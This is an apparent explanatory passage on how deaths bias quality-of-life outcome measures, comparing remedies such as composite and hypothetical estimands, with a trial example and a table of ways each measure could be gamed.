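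| Method | Careful home | Neglectful home | Apparent effect of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among the living | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Composite, death scored as 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| While alive, last score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hypothetical, if nobody had died | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Those who would survive in either home | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

All four remedies remove the false improvement, but only the composite shows that neglect did harm. The other three require deaths to be reported separately.

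Each remedy has a problem. The composite depends on the score given to death. Zero on EQ-5D means as bad as being dead, but on many other questionnaires it is the worst possible score. Giving that score to the dead implies that no life is worse than death. The hypothetical approach relies on guesses about people who have died, and Pham and colleagues doubt that it is well defined in cancer trials. The principal stratum is hard to identify because nobody can observe whether a person who survived in one home would also have survived in the other. Comparing all survivors works if the treatment has no effect on deaths, but here it would again give the false +0.10.

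Pham and colleagues tried all four methods on data from a radiotherapy trial of 686 patients whose cancer was pressing on the spinal cord. By week eight, 39% had died and another 25% were alive but had no score. Patients who had a single dose scored 2.8 to 4.0 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 than those who had several, depending on the method, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The methods agreed fairly well because deaths were similar in the two groups. The choice of method would matter much more in a trial of something that changes who survives, as hospital warning systems and home monitoring are meant to do.

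### How a system could cheat each measure

The table assumes that a system, or the people running it, will do whatever raises the score.

| Measure | What it misses | How to raise the score without better care |
|---|---|---|
| Average EQ-5D score | Deaths, loneliness, loss of freedom | Turn away the sickest people, or let them die |
| ICECAP-O | Deaths, and pain that leaves the five capabilities intact | Convince residents that they have choices they can't really use |
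| ASCOT | Deaths, and illness that social care doesn't affect | Tidy up before the survey and neglect medical problems |
| DEMQOL (carer version) and QUALIDEM | Deaths, and distress that carers can't see | Sedate restless residents, or pick the most cheerful proxy |
| QALYs | Most of life outside health, and fairness between people | Give priority to young, non-disabled patients |
| Equal value of life years gained | The quality of added years | Prolong life in states that the patient would refuse |
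| WELLBYs | People who can't answer, and hardship they have got used to | Coach the answers, or choose a convenient neutral point |
| Days alive and at home | What the days are like | Discharge patients early to families who can't cope |
| Welfare-adjusted life years (animals) | Pleasures, and feelings that vets misjudge | Choose breeds with a short normal lifespan, so that fewer years count as lost |
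| Cumulative pain | Pleasure and lost life | Kill animals young |
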